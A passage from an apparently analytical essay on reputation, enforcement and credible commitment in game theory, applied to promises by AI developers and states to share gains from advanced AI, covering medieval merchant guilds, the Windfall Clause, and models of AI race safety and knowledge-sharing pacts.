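This is a serious difficulty for promises to share the gains once advanced AI exists, including the idea, raised by Dennis and colleagues, of calming a race by promising rivals part of the winnings. The winner would have to share when it needs the others least. The problem would be easier to handle if the shift were gradual, since the parties could adjust the terms along the way, or if the winner still depended on foreign chips or customers. The partner's leverage may also be greatest well before a sudden shift. A government that expects to lose its bargaining power has reason to use it early, by withholding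 permits or exports while the developer still needs them, even if this delays a technology that would benefit both. In return for granting them, it could ask for something the developer cannot easily take back, such as money paid in advance, downloaded weights or shares in the company, though the shares would be only as secure as the law that protects them.

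## Theory of reputation when a strong party has many partners

A leading AI developer deals with many companies and governments at once, so a partner too weak to punish it alone might still be treated fairly if mistreating that partner would make others leave too. Milgrom, North and Weingast showed that reputation can keep people honest even in a community where any two members rarely meet, because someone who cheats one member can lose their reputation with the whole group.

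### How much other partners add

Suppose a dominant party has ten partners. Each deal yields 100 a year, of which the dominant party owes the partner 50. If a partner leaves, the dominant party can earn d = 45 a year with the same resources. At δ = 0.9, cheating a single partner brings in an extra 50 now, while the later losses are worth only 45 today, so a promise of 50 to that partner narrowly fails.

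If a second partner leaves in sympathy, the loss doubles to 90 and cheating no longer pays.

| Partners cheated | Partners who leave | Gain today | Value today of later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 450 |
| 9 | 10 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 450 |

However, a party that expects all ten partners to leave after a single breach has no reason to cheat only one. By cheating all ten at once, it gains 500 and loses 450. Both figures are ten times what they would be if it cheated one partner and only that partner left, so reputation adds no deterrent. A change of terms that takes effect for every customer on the same day could be such a breach.

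Reputation deters cheating more strongly if the dominant party cannot cheat all its partners at once. If payments fall due in different months, the other nine partners can leave as soon as the first goes unpaid, so the dominant party gains 50 and loses about 450. Reputation is also a stronger deterrent if some partners are harder to replace. Suppose the dominant party would earn only 20 without one particular partner. Losing that partner would cost it 30 a year, a present value of 270, which is 220 more than it would save by cheating. Cheating an ordinary partner gains the dominant party only 5 more than it loses, so this one valuable partner could protect up to 44 ordinary ones, provided it would leave if the dominant party cheated any of them.

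It is hard for a dominant party's other partners to punish a breach against one of them by leaving. They have to find out about the breach, which is easy with a missed payment and hard with a quiet drop in the quality of a service. They have to agree that it was a breach, even if the contract is vague and the dominant party disputes what happened. They also need somewhere else to go, and they have to prefer going there even though the dominant party may still be treating them well. A partner that gets 50 a year now and could get 30 elsewhere gives up 20 a year by leaving, so it will probably leave only if it expects to be the next victim or if someone punishes it for staying.

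A boycott also does no good if the dominant party is willing to lose its partners. With d = 60, it would rather lose a partner than pay 50, and the same is true if ten partners leave. A boycott can work, however, if a mass departure lowers d. For example, a developer can move its engineers from one country's project to another's, but not if all the countries leave together.

### Medieval rulers and foreign merchants

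Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modelled the difference between losing one partner and losing all of them in a 1994 paper on medieval trade. Greif restates the model and describes the history behind it in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. A ruler who wanted foreign merchants to visit promised to protect them and their goods. Once they arrived, he could save the cost of protecting them or take their goods. Attacking a distant port was expensive and risky, so in the model the merchants can punish him only by staying away and no longer paying tax.

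The value of trade in the model rises with the number of merchants up to an efficient level, where one merchant more or less makes practically no difference to the total. In a hypothetical city with 100 merchants, the yearly value of trade with x merchants is 10,000 − (100 − x)², so it is 10,000 when all of them come and 9,999 when one stays away. The city collects 20 per cent in tax and spends 10 per cent on protection, which leaves it 1,000 a year. If it neglects to protect one merchant, it saves 10. If that merchant never returns, it loses 0.1 a year, worth 0.9 today at δ = 0.9. In Greif's version the merchants are so many and so small that the loss is zero, so losing a cheated merchant's trade does not deter the ruler, however patient he is.

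News of the abuse does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose two other merchants hear about it and also stay away. Trade falls by 9, which costs the city 0.9 a year, or 8.1 today, still less than the 10 it saved. A fourth absentee would make the abuse unprofitable in this small example. But Greif shows that with very many small merchants, abusing a few of them is profitable as long as the number who hear of it is only a fixed multiple of the number abused, because the city's marginal loss is zero and so is any multiple of it.

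If all the merchants leave, the city loses 1,000 a year, worth 9,000 today, whereas neglecting every one of them would save only 1,000. What matters now is how much the *average* merchant is worth to the city. In symbols, the threat works if

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (τ − c),

where τ is the tax rate and c is the cost of protection, both as shares of the value of trade. A higher tax makes the ruler more trustworthy, since he has more to lose. The city in this example also has no reason to cheat everyone at once, unlike the dominant party with ten equal partners, because it earns far more from the average merchant over time than it could save by neglecting him.

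Merchants still have to keep to the boycott. An organisation that can only announce an embargo might succeed if merchants expect the city to cheat anyone who trades there during it. Greif finds this expectation implausible, because a city that has lost trade has good reason to welcome embargo-breakers. With fewer merchants around, each is worth more to the city, so its promises to those who keep trading are believable again. In the hypothetical city, up to 94 of the 100 merchants could trade safely during an embargo. Trade would fall by only 36, which costs the city about 32 in today's terms, less than the 40 it could save by cheating four merchants. Greif concludes that a guild may need power over its own members as well as a way to inform them.

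The model also explains why powerful rulers let foreign merchants organise. A guild that could punish a ruler made his promise believable, so more merchants came and paid tax. For the same reason, a developer that wanted governments to rely on its services might gain from helping them form a buyers' association, though the association could also bargain over the price.

### What happened in the trading cities

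Medieval merchants sometimes boycotted a ruler without much formal organisation. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders from the Maghreb a 10 per cent tariff, although Islamic law specified 5 per cent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the extra charge. The traders had a rival port, and anyone could check the tariff against the legal rate.

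The history of German merchants in Bruges is better evidence for Greif's argument. In 1280 they and most other foreign merchants left the city over repeated abuses and moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Two years of negotiation produced a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The German association in Bruges, the *Kontor*, had authority only over merchants who were in the city, so it could not stop other German merchants from trading there during an embargo.

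The German towns learned to discipline one another during a dispute with Norway. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns stopped exporting grain and beer to Norway and stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut them out of every *Kontor* abroad. A famine forced the Norwegians to settle. When the Germans next imposed an embargo on Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, they acted alone and won. Bruges kept to the resulting agreements, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years.

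By 1358, when the towns boycotted Bruges again, they had formed the Hansa, a league with a common assembly. The league threatened to permanently exclude anyone who broke the embargo. Bruges tried to split the league by offering privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused them, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. The new privileges were far more detailed, to prevent either side from interpreting them to suit itself.

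This sequence is fairly persuasive, because after 1282 the same city treated organised and unorganised merchants differently at the same time. But it includes only a handful of episodes, and other things also changed between 1280 and 1360. Some of Greif's other cases are less encouraging, including one in which an embargo extracted a promise from a ruler but did not make him keep it. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, on the route to the Persian Gulf, seized the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later the ruler promised compensation and good treatment, and the merchants came back. Robbers then took their goods and killed many of them, at a cost of 200,000 lire.

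Economists also disagree about how much the guilds had to police their own members. Von der Fehr and Harbord, in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, point out that medieval rulers often paid compensation to merchants they had wronged. In their repeated-game model, a guild's demand for compensation makes the boycott self-enforcing, so that no individual merchant wants to break it. An earlier version, *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2012), concludes that the guilds needed the power to restrict their membership but did not need a way to discipline members.

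The records show that guilds disciplined people, whether or not they had to. During the embargo on Tabriz, a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains and took the shortest route home, through the city. His father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted him because illness had forced him onto that route and he had carried no goods. Genoa apparently thought even a sick man passing through might weaken the embargo.

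Once the Hansa had organised successfully and its members were secure, it used its strength to crush competing groups of traders. An alliance of AI customers could do the same to countries it left out.

### A reputation for toughness

Dominant parties can build reputations too, and the most profitable reputation may be for never giving in. Economists studied this using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open. If it does, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Fighting is less profitable than sharing in any single town, but it might deter rivals elsewhere.

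The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this plan fails if everyone is fully rational and knows it. The store will share the market in the last town, where it has no later rivals to deter, so fighting in the town before that would not deter anyone either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Selten called this a paradox because hardly anyone would expect a real chain store to behave that way.

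Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small probability p that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary and invite every later rival to enter. Suppose a rival earns 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store shares the market, and b − 1 if it enters and the store starts a price war. A rival with n towns still to come, including its own, stays out if p is greater than bⁿ. If b is one half and p is one in a thousand, every rival stays out while more than ten towns remain, so the store rarely has to fight.

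Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result in a model where every profit-maximising store would rather share any single market than fight over it. They stress that there must be many potential entrants, because the store recovers the cost of a price war only by deterring later rivals. A reputation is therefore worth more the more often its owner can use it. Their examples include shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and IBM's response to makers of equipment that plugged into its computers. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines meant to deter later entrants.

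The same reasoning applies to a developer whose partners ask for a larger share. Suppose one country threatens to leave unless it gets an extra 10 a year, and losing it would cost the developer 15 a year. With no other partners, the developer would give in. But if giving in would lead nine more countries to make the same demand, it would cost 100 a year in total, and the developer would do better to let the first country leave. Having many partners can thus make a developer less generous, even if it also makes the developer more careful to keep its promises.

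Weaker parties can try the same tactic. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let a single rival challenge the store repeatedly while each side is unsure how tough the other is. This becomes a game of chicken, in which both keep fighting at a loss and hope the other will give up first. A union or an alliance of states that will negotiate many times could have good reason to hold out like this, though it would need enough money to survive the fight.

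### What a patient party can secure

A more general result applies to good reputations as well as fearsome ones. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. Suppose the short-lived players think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to in advance. If the long-lived player is patient enough, it then earns almost as much as if it had actually made that commitment. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

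*Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) gives an example with a firm and its customers. The firm can work hard or slack, and each customer buys either an expensive product or a cheap one without seeing which the firm chose. When the customer buys the expensive product, the firm earns 2 if it works hard and 3 if it slacks. When the customer buys the cheap one, the firm earns 0 if it works hard and 1 if it slacks. If everyone knows that the firm cares only about profit, and its discount factor δ is at least 0.5, its average earnings in equilibrium can be anywhere from 1 to 2. If customers instead think there is a small chance that the firm always works hard, the firm can secure at least 2δ in the simplest version of the example, or 1.8 at δ = 0.9.

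The firm can do so by working hard every time, whatever customers expect. In this example, customers buy the expensive product if they think hard work is at least 50% likely. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, shows that whenever customers think hard work is less than 50% likely and then see it, the probability they assign to the firm being one that always works hard at least doubles. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, it can double only nine times before it would exceed one, so customers will decline the expensive product in at most nine periods.

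This guarantee is for the strong party's income. In Mailath's example, customers also benefit because the firm would most like to commit to something that happens to help them, which is hard work. When the two sides are dividing 100 and the partner could earn 10 elsewhere, the strong party would most like to be known for never paying much more than 10. Reputation can then help it keep the partner's share low.

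Wolitzky notes that the guarantee can fail against a long-lived partner who also looks ahead, because that partner may suspect that the strong party would behave differently if the partner gave it what it wanted. Customers who buy once and governments that expect to bargain for decades might therefore get quite different results from the same developer.

### Why good reputations fade

All this assumes that partners see what the strong party does. Often they see only a rough sign of it, such as whether a meal was good, which depends on luck as well as the cook's effort. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player then cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest in a single meeting.

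A small lapse does little damage to a very good reputation. Suppose a service disappoints 10 per cent of the time when the developer keeps its promise and 40 per cent of the time when it cuts corners. A partner who is 99 per cent sure that the developer always keeps its promise will still be 96 per cent sure after one disappointment. The developer can therefore save some money by occasionally cutting corners, with little harm to its reputation. But after five disappointments in a row, the partner's confidence falls to about 9 per cent. As Cripps and colleagues explain, many small deviations eventually reveal what kind of player the partners are dealing with.

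The theorem doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg's result, which concerns a player's average income calculated at the start. A patient player may profit from a good reputation for a very long time before it wears out, and the theorem doesn't specify how long. The theorem also requires that partners observe the player's conduct imperfectly. If they can observe every breach with certainty, a reputation can last indefinitely. This is a reason to write promises as sums of money with dates rather than as pledges of effort or quality.

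Wolitzky describes two ways that later models restore lasting reputations. In the first, the strong player's character always has a small chance of changing, as it might when a company gets new owners or a new chief executive. Partners never become certain of its character, so the player has to keep proving itself. In the second, partners remember only the recent past. The strong player builds up trust, exploits the partner it is dealing with once its record looks clean, and starts again.

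### When strategies spread by imitation

In evolutionary models, people need not calculate like this. They tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the models show which habits survive in the population. *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies the *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. A dictator could split the sum equally or give almost nothing, and could treat recipients with good and bad reputations differently.

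After each game, an observer judged the dictator good or bad. The verdict could depend on the dictator's previous reputation, the recipient's reputation and the split. That makes eight possible situations with two possible verdicts each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible social norms. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much fairness each norm would produce in a population of 50.

When everyone had to play, a bad reputation did little to restrain dictators, and fairness stayed below 34 per cent under all 256 norms. Fairness rose above 55 per cent under sixteen norms when recipients could walk away from dictators with bad reputations half the time. Walking away left both players with nothing. When dictators with good reputations could instead avoid recipients with bad ones, fairness rose above 55 per cent under only ten norms.

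The comparison supports the idea that reputation needs an exit to be effective, and that the exit helps most when the weaker side has it. But 240 of the 256 norms still failed to reach that level when recipients could refuse. The model also favors recipients in ways that AI markets do not. Each player is equally likely to be dictator or recipient in the next game, and a refused dictator earns nothing from that game, which amounts to setting d at zero. Some of the successful norms are also strange. Under four of the ten that worked when good dictators could opt out, nearly everybody ended up with a bad reputation, and people shared equally with those who had one.

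Reputation can also penalize people for being poor. In Martinez-Vaquero (2023), *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, members of two groups meet at random and decide whether to help each other. Everyone sees and judges what they do. The model represents poverty as the share of cases in which a person who wants to help cannot. Observers judge the result and not the intention, so poorer people lose reputation for failures they could not avoid.

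Martinez-Vaquero then introduces a few intolerant people, who treat everyone in the other group as bad and also think badly of anyone who helps them. Intolerance spreads more easily when the groups are more unequal, though one family of norms resists it under all conditions. Tolerant members of a poor minority may start to favour rich people who discriminate against them over members of their own group. Redistribution prevents the spread of intolerance if it reduces inequality and comes before intolerance is established. The model covers only how intolerance begins to spread, not where the population ends up. Still, a poor country that misses a deadline because it lacks engineers could easily get a reputation for being unreliable, and a sharing scheme that relied on reputation might then exclude the countries that needed it most.

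### News media as a check on AI developers

One evolutionary model applies reputation directly to AI. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether press coverage could make developers build safe products without regulation. They mention several cases in which coverage seems to have changed a company's behaviour. For example, Google adjusted its search summaries after one recommended putting glue on pizza. After the news site Vox reported on contract clauses that kept departing employees from criticising OpenAI, the company dropped them.

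In the model, a developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.1. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users adopt everything and some adopt nothing. Others follow a careless news source that is right half the time, or pay 0.1 for a careful one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

If all users follow the careful source, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 per user and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so safety is more profitable. If all users adopt everything, the safe developer earns 0.3 and the unsafe one 0.4. With a mixture of the two kinds of user, safety is more profitable if at least about 31 per cent follow the careful source, and the rest benefit without contributing.

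Once most products are safe, a user who adopts everything earns 0.4, while one who pays the careful source for good information earns 0.26. Users therefore stop paying, unsafe developers return, and good information becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that safety and trust rose and fell in such cycles across a wide range of settings. Cooperation broke down when the careful source was too inaccurate, when it cost users more than about 0.35, or when safety cost developers more than about 0.25.

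The outcome also depended on the starting point. If nearly all developers are unsafe, users do better to refuse every product than to pay for information. Of more than a million starting positions, 38.6 per cent ended in collapse, with unsafe developers and users who adopted nothing. In one setting, starting with 50 per cent safe developers led to lasting cycles, while starting with 45 per cent led to collapse. Smaller simulated populations, whose members occasionally tried a new strategy at random, could recover from such a collapse.

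These results probably make the press look more effective than it is. In the model, press sources have no political or commercial bias, and each user listens to only one of them. Users lose nothing by turning down a product, and no developer is large enough to be hard to avoid. The model also includes only harm to the person who chooses the product. Careful users would avoid a chatbot that gave them bad medical advice, but they would have no reason to avoid a good one whose developer had broken its promises to authors or to poorer countries.

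## Models and designs of sharing agreements for AI

A promise to share the gains from advanced AI is easiest to make before anyone knows who will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies make this promise early, by signing a clause under which they would owe little or nothing unless their profits exceeded any company's to date. The proposal came from researchers at Oxford University, and its funders included OpenAI.

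### How the Windfall Clause works

The contract compares a company's yearly pre-tax profit with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A fixed sum would work less well because AI might make the economy so large that what counts as a windfall today would be an ordinary profit. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with a schedule that resembles income tax brackets.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
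|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of the profit, or about $49 each if divided equally among ten billion people.

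The threshold is very high. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, made profits equal to about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco made more than 0.1 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1 per cent. If world output were $100 trillion, a company could make $1 trillion in profit in a year and owe only $9 billion.

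The schedule also applies to each company separately, so it would collect much less from several very rich companies than from a single company with the same total profit. A single company that earned 4.5 per cent of gross world product would owe about 0.71 per cent of it, while five companies that each earned 0.9 per cent would owe a combined 0.04 per cent.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. A fund run by experts could pay for whatever projects did most for human welfare. A trust could name every living person as an equal beneficiary. Specialised teams could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Each would need protection against corruption and political pressure, such as a rule that managers from different countries must approve each grant.

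A company's reasons to sign are mostly about reputation. Customers might like it better, talented researchers might be easier to hire, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than those with a poor one, though an effect that large probably has other causes too. The company would begin to benefit as soon as it signed, even though it might never have to make the large payments.

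The expected cost is therefore small at first. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, its promise would have an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million, adjusted for inflation. But if the windfall arrived, the company would still owe payments worth about $4.9 trillion, more than 7,000 times the expected cost at signing.

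That difference also affects whether directors may sign, since they have a duty to act in the company's interest. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, as it would judge share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth perhaps $100 million. They later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that gain does not show that the original grant was improper.

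### Holding a giant company to its word

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars a year would try hard to avoid paying. It might book its profits in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. It might pay everything to shareholders first, but the law forbids dividends that leave a company unable to cover its debts. It might also sell its AI to a company that never signed the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid.

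This reply works for a sale after the windfall has become certain, but not for an earlier one, because a rising schedule rewards companies for selling while the windfall is still uncertain. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion in a single year. If it keeps the technology, its expected payment is about $49 billion. If it sells for the expected value of $500 billion, it owes 1 per cent of the $232 billion above the lowest threshold, or about $2.3 billion.

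In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a year's payment, while the people drafting the contract today might have $10 million. He doubted that any legal system had faced a contest in which one side could outspend the other a million to one. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in the 1990s, it spent several million dollars and they spent £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

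The ratio probably exaggerates the problem, because a second trillion dollars spent on lawyers would add very little. Other parties would also have money to spend, including governments made richer by economic growth. Cullen O'Keefe proposed choosing one or a few recipients with a large enough stake to sue. The contract could require the company to pay the recipient's legal costs, and could restrict how the company keeps its accounts and where it is legally based. O'Keefe thought the best option was to turn the promise into a security, a financial instrument like a bond or a share, which courts are used to enforcing.

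A more worrying possibility is that the company would bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might happen, since a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world. They suggest giving recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. That might make the two sides more equal in court, but it would not stop a government from changing the law.

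Even an honest court might award too little if a developer broke its promise to share a windfall. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is part of a series of essays meant to test the clause in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author, then a law student, shelved the series in 2023. Under English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which a court estimates from how likely the loss was at the time of the breach. If the developer broke its promise shortly before the windfall, a judge might regard the loss as too speculative to compensate. The recipient could instead ask the court to order the developer to keep its promise, but courts rarely do so when money would be an adequate remedy, and they refuse if the promise was simply a gift.

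A company may do better by breaking its promise. If it owes $488 billion and has a 40 per cent chance of losing in court, its expected bill is about $195 billion plus legal costs. Paying voluntarily makes sense only if losing would cost the company much more than the original debt, or if the breach would damage it in other ways. The agreement could include a penalty, but English courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A panel of AI experts could assess damages more accurately than a judge, though the company would want the panel to include sceptics.

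Reputation helps little at that stage, because a charity or a trust for humanity has nothing to withhold from the company. The enforceable share is therefore close to zero unless customers or governments act on the recipient's behalf. Paying in shares is a more promising solution, since English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss bonds that turn into shares once profits reach the windfall level, which have the added advantage of not putting off new investors. Shares handed over at signing would be safer still, because the company would transfer them while it was weak, but they would cost it far more than a promise it may never have to keep.

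The choice of recipient affects who gains power as well as who gets the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers, at the expense of ordinary corporate governance. The objection is fair for any version that lets managers steer the donations, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider giving companies some influence over the spending to win their support. It applies much less to a trust that pays everyone equally.

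### Whether companies would sign, and stay

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that companies in a dangerous race could have selfish reasons to sign a windfall clause. They build on a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which companies compete to build transformative AI. Each company has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other company gets 1 − e, while a disaster leaves everyone with 0.

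When all capabilities are public, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.2.

Now suppose both have pledged about 68 per cent of the prize to good causes, and value a donated dollar at 70 cents. Winning is then worth 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.7, or about 0.80. Losing is worth 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.7, or about 0.64. The difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.16, so the leader no longer gains by cutting corners and chooses full safety. Its expected payoff doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and its rival's more than triples.

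Companies may sign a sharing clause before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two companies and e = 0.5, they would pledge the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. In more dangerous races, such as those with more competitors, they would sign even if they valued donations less, because they would have more to gain from safety. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, to stop anyone from holding back while the others sign.

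Learning who is ahead rarely gives a company a reason to leave a sharing agreement. Once capabilities are public, some sharing clause benefits every company as long as they all value a donated dollar at 50 cents or more. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe without a clause, since it would give up money and gain no safety in return. Other leaders might want to renegotiate a very generous pledge, but would usually still prefer it to no clause.

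These results depend heavily on companies caring about the causes they fund. If they place no value on donations, the clause lowers the value of winning and of losing by the same proportion, and safety doesn't improve. Many researchers at AI companies might value a dollar of well-spent donations at 60 cents, but it is hard to imagine their investors doing so.

The model also assumes that the winner honours its pledge. After a safe victory in the example, the winner gets 0.80 if it does so and 1 if it keeps everything. If its rivals expect it to keep everything, the pledge no longer makes the race less intense, and safety falls back to 0.4. Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but reply that companies have much to gain from finding a credible way to commit. They do, but that incentive is not enough to make a pledge credible.

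### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) looks for a bargain that rival states would keep without a court to enforce it. The paper's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In an AI version, the leading state would share some of its discoveries, and the lagging state would give up the most dangerous line of research.

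Their formal model has two states, which decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research can produce useful discoveries but also accidents that harm both states. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows which. It gives a lasting advantage to the state that makes it and a lasting loss to the other. Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

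In one numerical example, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking it, so the laggard prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, the laggard poses so little threat that the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The pact arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are worth less, a distant laggard gives up even without a pact. If they are worth much more, no gap between leader and laggard makes both willing to cooperate. Surprisingly, a higher cost of losing the race can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager lowered that cost in their example, the leader would not share at any gap, because it had less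 to fear from the laggard.

Paying the laggard to stay out can be harder to sustain than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader makes yearly payments and continues its research, the gap grows and the leader has less reason to pay. The laggard expects the payments to stop eventually, so it would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader anticipates this and stops paying earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year until the deal collapses. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Payments do work in some cases, including a few where sharing knowledge does not, but they tend to fail when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away.

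Sharing knowledge has an advantage here because it keeps the laggard dangerous to the leader. In the simple calculation of the enforceable share, a promise collapsed when the stronger party's outside option suddenly improved. Under this pact, the leader shares enough knowledge to prevent that. Stafford and Trager found that the pact can hold under some conditions even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, and under others even if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

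The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the idea some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and in 1967 and 1968 they won guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on an ally's protection. There is also evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made some recipients more likely to seek weapons.

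The pact has two serious limits as a way to share the benefits of AI. It rewards only states that could plausibly win the race, so a country with no advanced AI programme would get nothing. It also covers only discoveries made during the race. The model ends when the leader develops transformative AI, which it keeps for itself, leaving the laggard worse off for having lost.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Like the nuclear bargain, this proposal separates useful technology from dangerous technology, but it would also require the leader to stop pursuing superintelligence. A leader that expected to build it first would need a strong reason to agree, such as a belief that doing so would probably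 be a disaster.

### Reputation during a race

Fear of being caught skipping precautions might restrain developers before anyone wins the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this in *To regulate or not*, using an evolutionary model in which companies copy whichever strategy earns more. In each round of development, a company either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The two companies in a race divide each round's income according to speed, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. A company that always skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it loses that round's income.

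If the prize is large and close, it outweighs everything else. Suppose two careful companies can expect 50 each from it. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, two careless companies can expect 30 each, after allowing for both the risk and their faster progress. But a careless company racing a careful one can expect 60, while the careful one gets nothing. Carelessness therefore spreads, even though everyone would be better off if both companies were careful.

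Han and colleagues find three zones in such a short race. If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 when s is 1.5, the danger is great enough that companies become careful without outside pressure. If p is below 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 for the same s, carelessness spreads and gives the companies a higher average payoff. The dilemma in the example occurs between these values, where only intervention can produce the better outcome. With more competitors, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where companies become careful on their own disappears.

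In a long race, by contrast, income along the way matters more than the prize. In one setting, each round brings in 4 and the prize is 10,000. The prize is worth 100 a round over 100 rounds, but 0.01 a round over a million. In a long race, carefulness spreads if either disaster or exposure is likely enough. Companies can even be too careful, meaning that more risk would raise their average payoff. This conclusion deserves some caution, because the model counts the companies' payoffs and leaves out people outside the race who might be harmed.

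Han and colleagues also consider what happens if a company that is found out loses its income in every later round as well, which is close to what people usually mean by ruining a company's reputation. In a long race, this penalty has the same effect as detecting every unsafe step. In a short race, it makes no difference, because a company will accept losing all its customers if it is about to win something worth far more. The same logic should apply to a broken promise to share.

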